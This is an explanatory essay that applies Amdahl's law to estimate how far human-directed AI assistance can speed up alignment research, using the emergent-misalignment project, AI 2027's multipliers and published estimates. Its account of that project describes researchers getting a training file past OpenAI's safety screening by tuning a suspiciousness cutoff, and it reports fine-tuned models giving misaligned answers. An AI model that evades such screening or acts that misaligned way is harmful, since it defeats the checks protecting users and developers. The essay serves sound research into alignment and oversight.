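# How far AI assistance directed by people can speed up alignment research: estimates from human bottlenecks

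## Background: the steps of research, Amdahl's law and what a speedup measures

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Much of it is experimental: researchers train a language model in a particular way, question it, and measure how its behavior has changed. Some of it is mathematical, and some is closer to philosophy, such as working out what would count as evidence that a highly capable system is safe. How much of the research AI can take over depends on this mix. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating the research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, stress that many tasks in the field are "fuzzy",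 meaning that they lack clear evaluation criteria and human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

Some plans for making advanced AI safe count on AI to speed up alignment research tenfold or much more. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most or all of the steps, including some or all of the judging. In human-directed assistance, AI does research tasks while people choose the problems, interpret the results and judge the work. Human-directed assistance keeps people in charge of the direction of the research, but they don't get faster when the AI does. If choosing, interpreting and judging take up a tenth of researchers' time, even an extremely fast AI can't make the research more than ten times faster unless those steps change too.

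### One project, step by step

In February 2025, researchers reported that a language model trained to write insecure code also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, who made the initial finding with Anna Sztyber-Betley, described the research in *Finding emergent misalignment*, with enough detail to sort it into steps.

In October 2024 the group had just submitted a different paper to a conference. They decided to strengthen it with more experiments rather than publish it as it was and move on, and Betley went back to an experiment that had failed. The plan had been to train a model to write code with security holes, then test whether it could report that it was doing so. Both decisions are problem selection, which is judgment. The experiment had failed because OpenAI, whose model they were training, automatically screens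 training files and had rejected this one as a violation of its usage policies.

The next step was execution. Betley deleted training examples that looked suspicious, such as those with variable names like "evil_payload". When that was not enough, Betley had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every example from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layman, then searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while still getting the file accepted. The training run followed. An AI system did part of this work in 2024, and a current coding agent could plausibly do all of it.

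While trying out the trained model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values, and was surprised by how low the answers were. Betley later could not say why the question came up, since the experiment was about code. Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe to see whether the model was really misaligned. The model refused, so they asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries they got a clearly misaligned answer. Typing the questions took seconds and was at most execution. Noticing that an answer was odd and picking a question that could show whether the oddness was real were both interpretation.

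To turn the chance observation into a finding, the group alternated between deciding what else could explain it (judgment) and building datasets and training models to test each explanation (execution). Owain Evans, who supervised the project, described these tests in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. One dataset had the same coding tasks with the vulnerabilities removed. Another kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class. The misalignment disappeared with the first dataset and mostly disappeared with the second, so the group hypothesized that the apparent intent behind the code matters, not only its content.

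*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions; the original model never did. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm. The scoring took judgment as well as execution. In a later experiment, on a model without the usual training as an assistant, some answers listed benign plans for ruling the world but included a command that deletes every file on a computer. The automatic grader would usually count such an answer as misaligned. The researchers decided that it was only more insecure code, tightened the filter, and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained something other than insecure code.

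The finished work was then evaluated. The group asked people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the people asked did not expect it. *Nature* received the paper in April 2025 and accepted it in November.

The judgment steps in research are choosing problems, interpreting results and evaluating finished work. The other steps, such as coding, running experiments, collecting data and drafting, are execution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work in nearly the same way, using "research" to mean choosing experiments, interpreting their results and picking which ideas to pursue next. Anthropic reported that, as of mid-2026, its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

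The judgment steps in Betley's project came throughout the project, between stretches of execution, and the next run often had to wait until someone had thought about the last one. Some of these steps were very short. The arithmetic depends on the judgment share, which is the fraction of researchers' working time, before AI help, that goes to judgment steps. The share doesn't reflect how important a step is. Betley's stray question took almost no time, but the whole result depended on it. The share is also hard to measure, because a researcher could log an afternoon of reading model outputs as either data collection or interpretation, and the choice changes the estimate.

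### Amdahl's law

Suppose a piece of research takes one unit of time without AI. A share p of that time is execution, and AI makes execution g times faster. Execution then takes p/g, while the judgment steps still take 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

As g grows, p/g approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which is one divided by the judgment share. This limit is the ceiling, the speedup that research approaches as execution time falls to zero and the judgment steps take as long as before.

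| Execution share (p) | Judgment share (1 − p) | Speedup if execution is 10x faster | Speedup if execution is 100x faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

A tenfold speedup therefore needs a judgment share below 10%, and the closer the share is to 10%, the faster execution has to be. At 9%, execution must become 91 times faster. At 5%, 19 times is enough, and at 1%, 11 times. Small errors in the share also change the ceiling a lot in this range. The ceiling is 20x at a share of 5% and 50x at 2%, and few research groups could say with confidence which of the two shares describes them.

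Amdahl's law comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was answering people who believed that connecting many processors was the way to make computers faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went to what Amdahl called data management housekeeping. That fraction had hardly changed in ten years, and the work looked sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might cut the housekeeping by a factor of two, but very probably not by three. These cuts would leave housekeeping at 20% or 13% of the original work, which limited the overall speed to roughly five to seven times that of a sequential machine. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

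Amdahl's 1967 paper contains no equations. Gustafson wrote out the formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) to argue that computer scientists were misusing it.

Amdahl's law can be applied to research by treating human judgment as the serial part of the work, in place of a program's sequential instructions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, does this for AI-assisted work in general, and concedes that the law is "ultimately just algebra on the definition of 'serial fraction'". The algebra holds, so any dispute has to be about whether a given research group meets the conditions behind it. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once AI was writing most of the company's code, which is one sign that its own organization meets those conditions, at least in part.

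### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to a fixed amount of work, done with and without AI. Gustafson objected that people who get a far more powerful computer use it to run bigger problems, and the sequential part then takes up a smaller share of the work. A separate question is whether research can grow in this way, with more experiments but the same human effort.

The formula also assumes that the shares are fixed and were measured before AI help. Shares measured afterwards can be very different, so it is easy to use the wrong ones. Suppose judgment takes 10% of a researcher's time, and AI makes execution, the other 90%, ten times faster. Work that used to take 1 unit of time now takes 0.19, of which judgment takes 0.10, or 53%. Putting 53% into the formula gives a ceiling of 1.9x. That is the correct ceiling on further speedup, but the ceiling relative to research without AI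 is 10x (the 5.3x already gained times the remaining 1.9x).

Treating the shares as fixed also leaves out new judgment work. People may have to check an AI's output in ways they never had to check their own. If judgment takes 10% of the original time and this checking adds another 5%, the maximum speedup drops from 10x to 6.7x.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a researcher can read the results of one experiment while AI runs three others. Suppose a project used to take 400 hours, 40 of them judgment. A researcher who never has to wait for the AI can finish ten such projects in 400 hours, but no more, because each still needs 40 hours of judgment. Overlapping the steps lets a team reach this tenfold limit without instantaneous execution, but it does not raise the limit. Any single project still takes as long as the formula implies.

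Finally, the formula assumes that extra execution cannot make up for scarce judgment. Betley's project suggests that sometimes it could. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question produced a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and Betley did not sample the model a hundred times, so luck played a part. A cheap automated sweep over thousands of questions might have found the effect without anyone having a hunch. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, treats the strict bottleneck as the special case where this elasticity is zero.

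### Four meanings of "uplift"

A ceiling is a limit on a speedup. People use "speedup", "uplift" and "productivity gain" for several different quantities. In spring 2026 Anthropic published a survey in which the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4x meant, and he listed four things people might mean by such a figure.

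An invented team shows how much they can differ. Its ten researchers work a total of 400 hours a week. Before AI, they finished one project a week, which took 200 hours of judgment and 200 hours of execution. AI makes execution ten times faster, so a project now takes 220 hours. In a typical week, the team now spends 330 hours finishing one and a half projects and the other 70 hours having AI build dashboards and run extra analyses that it would never have bothered with before. Those extras would have taken 700 hours by hand. The team leader thinks they are worth about 0.4 of a project.

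| Notion | Meaning | The team's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it | 1.9x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff, equally skilled but without AI, would be as productive | 2.5x |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer this week's work would take without AI | 3.25x |
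| Fraction of work done by AI | The share of the work that AI does, by some way of counting | 77% |

The 1.9x comes from counting output in projects. A week now produces 1.5 projects plus extras worth 0.4 of a project, compared with 1 project before. The 3.25x comes from counting the hours this work would take by hand. The 1.5 projects would take 600 hours and the extras 700, so 1,300 hours of work gets done in a 400-hour week. AI does 300 hours of project execution and all 700 hours of extras, which is 1,000 of the 1,300 hours, or 77%.

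The 2.5x is the team leader's guess, as it would be in a real team. Ten people working 1.9 times faster would match the team's output, but nineteen people at normal speed would produce less, because they would have to divide up the problems, keep one another informed and wait for the same results. Greenblatt therefore thinks a parallel labor acceleration is worth much less than a serial one of the same size.

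All four figures describe the same week, and confusing them leads to bad estimates. Someone who heard that AI does 77% of the team's work might use 77% as p in Amdahl's formula and get a ceiling of 4.3x. The correct p is 50%, the share of hours spent on execution before AI, which gives a ceiling of 2x. Redwood Research similarly warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial labor acceleration. The share of work done by AI is also hard to define. It can mean the share of lines of code, for example, and it is unclear how to count the hours people spend learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

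### Speed, value and overall progress

The gap between 1.9x and 3.25x in the invented week comes from the dashboards and extra analyses, which were slow to make by hand and not worth much. METR (2026) analyzes this gap in general. It distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had AI ("old tasks"), the time it saves on the tasks they choose once they have it ("new tasks"), and the gain in the value of what they produce. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two time savings. The saving on old tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of moving toward work that AI has made faster, and the saving on new tasks overstates it by including work that nobody would have done by hand.

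In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each. The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Measured by the new output, which would take twelve hours without AI, the uplift is 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, value rises by 41%.

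The three figures are close here because AI helps only a little. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, they become 67%, 124% and 200%. METR staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a task of little value that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

The ordering depends on people dividing their time to get the most value and knowing accurately how much AI helps on each task. If they misjudge that, as people often do, the ordering can reverse. Still, self-reports show the expected pattern. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was a 3x change in speed but a 1.4x to 2x change in value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) likewise treats savings of about 1.5x to 13x on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper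 bound on the true gain.

An alignment research group that runs three times as many experiments has not tripled its progress if most of them answer questions that nobody needed answered. Working out which questions matter takes judgment, so the value of faster experiments depends on the judgment steps.

Value per researcher also differs from progress, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. The overall research speedup is how many times faster research progresses, taking into account labor, compute and other inputs. Greenblatt's rough formula for AI research and development multiplies serial labor acceleration, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in experiment compute, raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 4x serial labor acceleration speeds up research and development about 2.15x.

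Kwa estimates the speedup at Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model converts this increase into a serial labor acceleration of about 2.8x. This is above the Amdahl ceiling of 2x for a 50% share because the model lets extra code partly make up for other work. Applying Greenblatt's exponent to 2.8x gives a speedup of about 1.8x for research and development as a whole. So 8x, 2.8x and 1.8x can all describe the same company in the same quarter. The 8x figure is probably inflated, because Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain.

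Because Amdahl's law starts from researchers' hours, its ceilings are limits on serial labor acceleration. A figure for speed on new tasks can exceed these ceilings without contradicting them, as the invented team's 3.25x does. The overall research speedup will usually fall short of the ceiling unless compute grows too.

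## The speedups assumed in plans for automated alignment research

Plans for automated alignment research need large speedups partly because AI would speed up other research too. Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI accelerates work on more capable systems while safety work is still limited by slow, scarce human labor. The speedups in published plans and forecasts range from 5x to more than 50,000x. Some are multiples of labor hours and others of algorithmic progress. At the largest speedups, people would do almost none of the judging.

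### Thousands of years of work every week

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to work out by mid-2027 how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, and OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort. Leike explained in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then have it work out how to align more capable successors.

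Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would at some point start improving very quickly, perhaps by a lot from one week to the next. He thought a good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", but he did not predict that the team would achieve this.

Stephen McAleese, whose own estimates of the achievable speedup were far lower, worked out what the figure implies. At the low end, doing 1,000 years of work in one week is a 52,000-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, people can then do at most one part in 52,000 of the original work, even if AI does the rest instantly, so AI has to do at least about 99.998% of it. Someone with a 40-hour week would have less than three seconds to direct and judge each week's worth of research.

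This calculation compares the AI's output with that of a single researcher, but Leike spoke of "equivalent work", which is a quantity of labor, and a team of 50 already does 50 weeks of work every week. For that team, 1,000 years of work a week is a 1,040-fold increase, and people could still do about 0.1% of the work. That is close to the share Leike left to people in the interview, where he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to get "10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output". Those shares give ceilings of 100x and 1,000x, but only if a share of tasks is also the same share of hours. If the last 0.1% of tasks take ten times as long as the average task, they make up about 1% of the hours, and the ceiling falls from 1,000x to about 100x.

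The amount of labor is also a poor measure of progress, since adding researchers helps less than making them faster. Leike did not specify how much of the 1,000 years would come from greater speed and how much from running more copies.

Leike divided alignment work into ordinary machine learning work, such as implementing and running experiments, and questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve oversight of AI. He expected the wider field to automate the ordinary work and considered it his team's job to automate the rest, so AI would also do most of the judging about which problems to work on.

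Filan doubted that small, well-scoped tasks could add up to this, since working out what is needed is a large part of the difficulty. Leike agreed that it is, but thought that "look at the results and suggest what to do next" could be one of the small tasks. People would train the AI by rating whether its suggestions looked better than their own ideas, and would then not have to apply the same judgment again on every project.

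Leike still thought that "humans should always stay in the loop somehow", and expected some people to keep trying to understand at a high level what the AI was doing. But nobody could look at all the work if the AI did as much as millions of people. He relied on research being easier to evaluate than to do, and on AI assistants that help people evaluate it, for example by pointing out bugs in another model's code. His figures are for automated alignment research with human oversight, and a team that chose every problem and interpreted every result itself could not come near them.

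### OpenAI's current goal

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but widened it to AI research in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. It also reports that the company has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

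OpenAI gives no speedup multiplier for the 2028 system. For now, people at the company decide what to work on, which ideas and results to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies. How much the 2028 system could speed up alignment research therefore depends on what "human supervision" will mean. People might approve each experiment or only read a summary once a week, and the maximum speedup would be very different in the two cases.

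*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that Amdahl's law also gives companies a reason to loosen supervision over time. Each further step handed to AI brings a bigger speedup than the one before. Lowering the share of work that needs human judgment from 50% to 45% raises the maximum speedup only from 2x to 2.2x, but lowering it from 10% to 5% raises the maximum from 10x to 20x. So a company that has automated nearly everything else has the most to gain from automating the remaining judgment.

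Pistillo and colleagues find that people at the leading companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. They also write that companies expect to have no people left in the process by some point in 2027 or 2028. This may overstate OpenAI's expectations, since its stated goal for March 2028 includes human supervision. Human direction is also temporary in the automated-alignment plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which developers give AI agents the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks.

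### The progress multipliers in AI 2027

The best-known large multipliers come from AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the numbers behind this timeline. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is how many weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help equal one week with it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute, so the multiplier excludes gains from large increases in compute.

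In AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario has AI speeding up software progress 1.5x in early 2026. The multiplier then rises with each milestone.

| Milestone | Definition | Multiplier | Who chooses experiments and interprets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding work of the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5x | Mostly people |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25x | AI |
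| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250x | AI |
| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000x | AI |

People still direct the research when it is sped up 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite scientists managing large teams of AI agents that carry out their ideas. Coding becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. Under Amdahl's law, a 100x speedup in coding gives 5x overall only if coding used to take about 81% of research time.

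Kokotajlo and Lifland expect researchers to reorganize their work once code takes little effort to produce. A company could give all its compute to its most valuable project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guess that this would give a 1.5x to 3x speedup. Running smaller experiments and wasting less compute on bugs would each contribute another 1.2x to 2x, and more elaborate experiments 1.1x to 1.5x. They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The combined estimate is 5.8x, which they round down to 5x and call a guess.

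The 25x estimate is for AI that does all the labor. In one derivation, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with employees who work 30 times faster on the same total compute, and so have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. From small informal polls, they estimate that this cut in compute would slow research to 22% of its pace, which reduces the 30x speedup to about 7x. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making every worker as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The lack of diversity among copies roughly halves the result, to 26x. A separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies gave 24x after adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied the individual gains together, as they had done for the coder, but rejected the result of 417x as too high. The same method produced the 5x estimate for the coder, which is some reason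 to doubt that estimate as well.

The 250x and 2,000x figures are extrapolated from how much more the best human researchers achieve than typical ones. Nobody has observed the returns to research skill that far outside the human range.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. A significant part of the change comes from assuming smaller speedups before full automation, while people still do part of the work.

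These multipliers are all estimates for making AI more capable, not for alignment research. A researcher trying to make AI more capable can often train a model and see whether its scores went up. In alignment research it is often unclear what would count as success, so people would probably need to spend more time interpreting and evaluating each experiment. Even the 5x may be too high for alignment research that people direct.

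### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that AI 2027 was a bet against Amdahl's law. In his example, AI research and development consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with the last ten, progress can't become more than 100 times faster, because those ten make up at least 1% of the work. That limit would rule out speedups of both 250x and 2,000x.

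Ryan Greenblatt replied that the definitions of the milestones already exclude this case. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition also requires it to work 30 times faster than the best human researcher. So even where the AI is no better than people, it does the work 30 times faster, and running many copies can often speed it up further. Since no step runs at human speed, anything that still limits progress has to be compute or some other input that isn't labor.

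Newman largely accepted this. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover only what people with that job title do, and he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress once AI reached a milestone. But because a broader definition is harder to meet, he thought he might now expect AI to take longer to reach the milestones. He also pointed out that many fast copies of an AI may not be worth much if their work is poor. If they choose experiments badly, for example, people would still have to choose the experiments.

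He was still unsure how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups are possible while supplies of compute, data and human experts stay roughly fixed. He also wanted a full list of the activities that go into building a better model, and knew of no public attempt at one. Greenblatt also thought the multipliers in AI 2027 were too high.

The reply to Newman works because it leaves no essential step to people. The figures of 25x and above therefore can't be used to estimate the speedup of research in which people choose the problems, interpret the results and judge the work. Such research is designed to include something like Newman's last ten activities, so his original argument applies in full.

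In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman suggests that a 2,500x speedup could come from choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each one, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 25 times less compute for each. The first two gains come from better judgment and multiply to 50x. The other 50x comes from running more experiments without bugs. If people's judgment doesn't improve, they would have to choose and interpret 50 times as many experiments as before.

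### A company with slow researchers

Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, so Greenblatt asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than real researchers and are no better than the median American machine learning researcher. Even with as much compute as OpenAI, this company would surely progress much more slowly. Greenblatt's argument was that if slow researchers are such a handicap, very fast ones should be a comparable advantage.

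*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and a week to work. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all world-class, and 50 years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then bring at least a similar speedup, and his best guess is about 20x.

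The inference from the slow company to the fast one depends on how labor and compute combine. Suppose that half of a project's time goes to people working and half to waiting for experiments, and that the two never overlap. If people work 50 times more slowly, the project takes 25.5 times as long. If they work 50 times faster, it still takes 51% of the original time, a speedup of just under 2x. In this model, a large slowdown from slower work does not imply a large speedup from faster work. In Greenblatt's rough formula for research and development, serial labor has an exponent of 0.55, so a 50-fold change in labor speed changes the pace of progress by 8.6x in either direction. We can't tell from the thought experiment which model is closer to the truth.

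Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times as much water would hardly increase the harvest. They doubt that AI research is like this. Researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much compute as researchers in 2012, so the field has made progress at very different ratios of compute to labor.

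Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people. If the aliens reasoned the same way about a company running at human speed, they would be right to expect a large gain. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people should expect a similar gain from the next step up, unless they have evidence that they are near some limit. But the share of a project's time taken by a group's own work is such evidence, and either group could measure it by keeping records. In the half-and-half example, it is 98% for the aliens and 50% for us. Greenblatt accepts that an analysis of what drives research could in principle show that the two cases differ, though he doubts that anyone can do it reliably.

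Everyone at AutomatedCorp is an AI, so judgment speeds up along with everything else. A fair comparison for human-directed assistance would change only the speed of execution. With a judgment share of 10%, making execution 50 times slower makes a project take 45 times as long, but making execution 50 times faster speeds the project up only 8.5x. The thought experiment is a reasonable argument that fully automated research could be much faster than today's, but it doesn't support speedups above the ceiling when people keep the judgment steps.

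### A critical period of 6 to 12 months

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, traces this expectation to what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. The claim is that AI capability is what limits the productivity of alignment research, so more capable AI, which brings greater risks, also makes research on those risks more productive.

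The claim implies a large speedup, because for most of the work to fall within the period, more has to get done in those months than in all the time before. If the earlier work amounts to ten years at the old pace, a 12-month period needs a speedup of more than 10x and a 6-month period more than 20x. If it amounts to five years, they need more than 5x and 10x. A plan that relies on such a period while people direct the research therefore needs either a judgment share well below what the example project in the previous section suggests, or a way for the same people to judge much more work.

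AI 2027 has an even shorter period. In its good ending, the leading company slows down and switches to a safer way of developing AI. It is only a few months ahead of its Chinese competitor, so its staff have little time to test their methods and can't be sure that their AI is aligned, though it turns out to be. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but had trouble finding one with realistic geopolitics. The few months come from the race between countries, not from an estimate of how long the research would take.

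*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* rejects the assumption behind the critical period, arguing that structural barriers are the main limit on useful automated alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If this is right, better models won't bring a matching rise in productivity, and a research organization will enter the critical period with roughly the capacity it has already built. Hiring and training people who can judge alignment research probably takes longer than 6 months.

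Leike described a version of this problem in 2023, when Filan brought up experiments in which legal experts check whether an AI has misled people who know little law. Leike saw problems with doing the same for alignment research, because there are few alignment researchers, their time is very expensive, and they disagree about many things. An organization could respond by training more alignment researchers early. Ten times as many competent judges could evaluate ten times as many projects even if none of them got faster, though they would also have to agree on what counts as good work.

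The objection is weaker if AI can take over the judging. Evaluation is a problem in many fields, and Carlsmith takes some comfort in expecting companies to work hard to solve it wherever it blocks valuable automation. But those solutions could arrive after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

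## Published estimates for alignment research directed by people

Estimates of how much AI can speed up alignment research while people direct it mostly fall between 1.5x and 10x. They are far lower than the multipliers in AI 2027 or Leike's figure of thousands of years of work a week. Each is one person's judgment, published in a blog post, memo or comment, and none is based on timing research with and without AI. The people making them also had very different AI systems in mind, so the date of an estimate matters almost as much as the number.

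### Two guesses from 2023

A 2023 proposal called "cyborgism" was to speed up alignment research with tools that extend what a person can do, instead of training AI agents to do research by themselves. In one such tool, Loom, a language model writes many possible continuations of a text and a person picks which branches to follow. One commenter said they would be very surprised if this approach made research even 50% faster. They cited Amdahl's law, arguing that the person is the serial part of the process, so autonomous agents would outpace research done this way. Another commenter agreed that agents would win eventually, but thought it was still an open question how far research steered by people could go.

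Calculating a maximum speedup with Amdahl's law requires the share of time taken by human work, which the commenter didn't give. A maximum of 1.5x would mean that people's own work took up two-thirds of the original time. That was a reasonable guess for the models available then, which could suggest ideas and draft text but could rarely carry out an experiment, so people had to do most of the execution as well as the judging.

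Later that year Stephen McAleese guessed that AI below human level might double researchers' productivity, and did not expect much more. McAleese was considering GPT-4 and somewhat better systems, and thought they could be very good at spotting bugs, analyzing data, summarizing and explaining. But Leike had said that OpenAI was having little success getting useful alignment work out of GPT-4. McAleese also thought that alignment research can require deep knowledge of philosophy, mathematics, economics and machine learning, which a weaker system would lack.

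Both guesses are now mostly of historical interest, because current agents can run whole experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer a 1.7x speedup from AI. METR's range for the total speedup is wide, from 1.3x to 3x, and the estimate covers AI development in general. Still, it suggests that AI can speed up an organization's progress by more than 50% while people set the goals.

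### A hundred hours to write, one hour to evaluate

McAleese also worked through a more ambitious scenario, similar to one Leike had described. In it, AI writes complete papers, with experiments and graphs, and human researchers read and evaluate them. If a paper takes 100 hours to write by hand and one hour to evaluate, and the AI writes it instantly, people can evaluate 100 papers in the time it used to take to write one. That is a 100x speedup, or about two years of research every week.

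In this scenario AI chooses the problem and interprets the results, and people keep only the final evaluation. Suppose that people take the other two steps back, and that these used to take 10 of the 100 hours. Each paper now needs 11 hours of human time:

speedup = 100 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9.1

The ten-hour figure is invented, and it leaves a researcher little more than one working day to pick the question, interpret every result and decide on each next experiment. If these steps take 20 hours, the speedup falls to 4.8x.

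The extra hours also change which steps are most worth speeding up. Halving the evaluation time would double the speedup to 200x in the original scenario, but would raise it only from 9.1x to 9.5x once people spend 10 hours on the earlier steps.

The 100x figure also assumes that the AI's papers are as useful as people's. If only one in ten is, people have to evaluate ten papers for each useful one, and the speedup in the original scenario falls to 10x, even though AI does all the choosing and interpreting.

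### An estimate of 3–5x, revised two months later

The most detailed estimate comes from Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. In mid-2025 Braun published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. About a year earlier, Braun had thought speedups of 2–3x plausible but expected 10x to require AI so capable that it might well try to take over. In the new post, Braun estimated that existing models could give a 3–5x speedup after 6 to 12 months of work on the tools around them, and that slightly better models, which Braun still considered safe, could give 10x.

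Braun's team was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's parameters (the numbers set during training) into parts that people can understand separately. The team tested its methods on toy models, which are tiny networks trained on simple artificial tasks. Most of its time went into repeating one cycle:

1. Run a hyperparameter sweep, which means training many times with different settings.
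2. Look at the metrics and figures, and think about what might be going wrong.
3. Either run more sweeps, or design a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimize) or some other change to the training process.

According to Braun, a single very wide sweep was not a practical replacement for many rounds of this because the team had more than 20 possible loss functions and other variations to test, and wanted to know how the settings affected the results and one another. That usually meant trying every combination. With six settings and four values for each, a full grid takes 4,096 training runs, and it has to be repeated for each loss function. Very wide sweeps also take a long time without hundreds of processors, and people then need a long time to digest the output.

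Braun proposed having a large fleet of AI agents run the cycle. Each would run it a few times by itself, since the models of the day tended to go off track if left for longer. People would review an AI-selected list of results and ideas, and tell the agents which directions to explore. Most of the gain would come from repeatedly running a sweep, analyzing it and running another. Braun thought designing good new loss functions was too difficult for the models, but that a strong researcher who saw several of their suggestions might get an idea from one.

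This arrangement gives AI some of the judgment steps as well as the execution. An agent that reads the output of one sweep and decides on the next is interpreting results and, on a small scale, choosing problems. Braun thought this was possible because the analysis could usually rely on concrete metrics and took little thought. Reaching 10x would give AI more of the judgment, since it needs models that can complete more cycles alone and give people better ideas and analysis. So neither figure is an estimate for research in which people interpret every result themselves.

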